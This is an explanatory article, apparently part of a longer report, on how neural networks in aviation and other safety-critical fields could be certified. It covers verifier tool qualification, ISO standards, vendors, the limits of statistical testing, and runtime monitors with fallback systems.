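Researchers have taken one image network further through the existing standards, at least on paper. It finds and reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites this work as a demonstration that machine learning can fit conventional development processes up to level C, where a failure could noticeably reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload.

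*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* first made the argument one level lower. It goes through the DO-178C objectives and concludes that a learned system can meet those for level D despite its "major incompatibilities" with traditional development. This is possible because level D doesn't require structural coverage or a check of the source code against detailed requirements, the two demands that a network cannot sensibly meet.

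The researchers used two networks of different design to reach level C, because aviation's system-level rules allow two independent parts to meet a stricter level together than either meets alone. Suppose each network misreads one sign in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same sign only once in a million signs, and the system could warn the pilot whenever they disagreed. But if one in ten of the errors has a shared cause, such as fog, both networks fail about once in 10,000 signs, which is about 100 times as often as if their errors were independent.

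The step from D to C therefore relies on redundancy and careful data management rather than on a verifier's proof. A proof about pixel noise would not have helped much, because it can't show that two networks fail on different real photographs. The work is also a researchers' case study of how an applicant could argue, and no authority has approved an aircraft system based on it.

### What a company would have to show about its verifier

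Tool qualification under the DO-330 standard is meant to ensure that an automated tool does a job at least as well as a person would, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, a publication of the US aerospace industry association (AIA). A verifier falls under the two most lenient of the five qualification levels because it can only miss an error in the aircraft's software, while a compiler can introduce one.

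For software at level C or D, the tool falls under the most lenient qualification level. The user has to write down what the tool must do in the project and show by testing that it does so, which doesn't require access to its source code. Benchmarks with known answers, such as those introduced in the annual competition, are a natural starting point. For software at level A or B, if a proof replaces other verification work, the next stricter qualification level applies, and the tool's developers have to supply evidence about how they built it. This would be difficult for a research tool that changes every few months, or for one that an AI agent wrote.

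A company may be able to avoid much of this work. In its September paper, EASA states as a general principle that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. By the same reasoning, a counterexample from any verifier can be used immediately, because running the network on it confirms it. If a verifier produces proof certificates, the small program that checks them would need qualification instead of the verifier. The fastest verifiers do not produce certificates, so for now their users would have to qualify the verifier itself.

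### Standards outside aviation

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is the only one of these documents that deals mainly with formal methods. Part 2, a voluntary standard of 23 pages, covers how to select, apply and manage them throughout a network's life. It describes four kinds of property:

- stability, how far the output stays the same when inputs change
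- sensitivity, how far the output varies with the inputs
- relevance, which inputs influence the output most
- reachability, whether a system can get into a given set of states

ISO/IEC presents formal methods as complementary to statistical testing. Statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis. The standard notes the main weakness of local robustness, that a guarantee for one test example does not extend to others. Engineers can specify global properties where inputs have a clear meaning, as in collision avoidance, but according to the standard, local properties are more common because they are easier to specify. The standard overstates how well formal methods scale. It says they apply to all types of neural network despite some difficulties with size, but they can currently prove almost nothing of practical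 interest about a large language model.

An engineer can use the standard to organise verification work and explain it to an assessor. But following the standard does not show that the chosen ε reflects a real disturbance, nor does it entitle anyone to approval in any industry.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's established approach to functional safety to AI components. It calls for a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, recommends formal verification for safety-critical software, according to a summary of a draft ISO/IEC (2025) specification on verifying AI systems. That recommendation concerns conventional software, so it sets a precedent for proofs about neural networks but does not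 endorse them.

Regulators also differ in how early they get involved. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that the FAA generally takes part early in development, while the US road safety regulator more often comes in near the end. An aircraft manufacturer can therefore agree with the authority in advance on how much a proof would count as evidence of safety, but a car maker in the United States mostly has to decide this for itself.

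The National Academies want all manufacturers to "demonstrate and/or prove" that their systems are safe enough before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents. They conclude in their report that this will take new standards, regulations and testing methods. That is a reason to research verifiers, among other techniques, but it doesn't show that verifiers are ready.

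### Who sells verifiers

Several companies now offer verification as a product. MathWorks, whose software many aerospace and car engineers already use, provides an interface to α,β-CROWN, so engineers can run the competition's winning tool without learning a research code base. MathWorks also hosts the recording of Clavière's talk on avionics, which also serves as publicity for this kind of work. Companies that want to use PyRAT need an agreement with its developer, CEA, because the free licence is only for academics. Safe Intelligence, a spin-out of Imperial College London, came out of the research group that developed the verifier VeriNet.

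Numalis has the most complicated interests. The company, which has said it has 23 staff, sells a verifier to the aviation, defence, rail and health industries. In slides on EASA's website, it presents itself as an editor of ISO/IEC standards on AI robustness, and it helped carry out EASA's study of verification methods. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because expertise in this field is scarce, but a favourable remark about formal methods in a standard or study carries less weight if a vendor helped write it.

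These products suggest that some engineers want verifiers, perhaps for debugging or research, but they are not evidence that an authority has accepted the results. A vendor whose proof had earned certification credit would have good reason to announce it.

### How far testing can go

A proof has to compete with other evidence, and the most obvious rival is a large number of tests. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it is used, and the tests are independent and resemble real use. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is

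(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n. With 300 successful tests, the limit is 1%. To show that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, a developer needs about 3 billion tests without a failure.

In aviation, a catastrophic failure of a system may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. Less serious failures may occur more often. These limits apply to the whole system, and DO-178C sets no failure rates for software, but the limits show what statistics could contribute. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

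| Level | Highest failure rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | about 5 weeks |

A developer could plausibly collect such evidence for level C. Statistics are therefore most convincing at the levels where authorities currently admit networks, which reduces the need for proofs there. Proofs would add most at levels A and B, where authorities don't yet admit networks. This may explain much of the slow uptake of verification tools in aviation.

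A single processor could run 3 billion tests in about 17 hours at 20 microseconds each, the time per run for the small collision avoidance networks. Obtaining tests that are independent and representative is harder. Readings taken a second apart on the same flight are nearly identical, so an hour of flight does not count as 3,600 tests. A simulator can generate billions of situations, but only of the kinds its designers thought of. If the developer retrains the network, the earlier tests no longer count and testing must start over, whereas the developer can simply rerun a verifier.

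Proponents of some statistical methods claim that they need far fewer tests. One such method is RoMA, which Levy and Perl propose for regulators. A program makes small random changes to an input and each time records the highest score of any wrong label. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and calculates how much of the curve lies above a danger threshold. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the average, and only about one billionth of a bell curve lies beyond that point. A few hundred samples thus seem to establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

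But nobody has observed anything near the threshold. If 1% of the changes come from a wider curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the failure rate is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, over 10,000 times higher. A few hundred samples could easily fail to reveal the difference. RoMA checks whether the scores follow a bell curve and can rescale them if they don't. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption doesn't hold in some cases, such as language models with random typing errors.

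They also report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact failure rates on collision avoidance networks, in under 16 minutes. This supports using RoMA to measure common failures. But if the 1% means one percentage point, the error could be up to ten million times the limit for catastrophic failures.

Levy and Perl extend the result from single inputs to a whole category by averaging over randomly chosen examples, and they use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. About 18,400 examples give 95% confidence that the average is within one percentage point of the true value, but getting within 10⁻⁹ would take about 2 × 10¹⁸. The method assumes random disturbances, so its results don't cover deliberate attacks. Its great practical advantage over a verifier is that it needs no access to the weights.

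Conformal prediction, a more cautious technique, attaches a margin of error to each prediction. Suppose engineers test a bearing-life estimator on 99 bearings with known lifetimes and sort the errors by size. If the next bearing comes from the same population, there is at least a 95% probability that its error will be no larger than the 95th smallest of those 99. The method doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve or require any knowledge of the network. But the 95% is an average over all bearings, so the margin could be wrong much more often for one rare type. A guarantee of one miss in a billion would again need about a billion examples.

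### Monitors and fallback systems

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes fail, and limit the consequences. A runtime monitor is a simple program that watches the network and hands control to a conventional system when something looks wrong. Cofer's slides include a demonstration by Collins with an intentionally defective network. Evans quotes Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation, who says that if the model fails, the aircraft detects it, alerts the pilot and "falls back to a safe mode". In its guidance, EASA also expects additional safety measures where developers cannot fully explain how a network works.

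Suppose a network gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these outputs. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous output gets through once in a million hours. To reach once in a billion hours, the monitor could miss only one in a million. That is feasible if the check is simple arithmetic that engineers can verify with conventional methods, such as a limit on a drug dose, but not if the monitor has to decide whether a camera image contains a pedestrian, because it would then need the same ability as the network. An aircraft also needs a fallback for when the monitor rejects an output. A function that advises on cruise level can show no advice, but a drone about to collide still has to act.

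*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a systematic review of certification methods which found that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on the system's design each cover only some of the objectives. Verification and monitoring work well together for networks with a few measured inputs. A verifier can prove that the network behaves correctly for all readings within stated ranges, and a monitor can check with a handful of comparisons whether the current readings are within those ranges. If they aren't, the conventional system takes over. The developer then knows that the network won't be in control outside the proved region, without having to estimate how often an aircraft will leave it.
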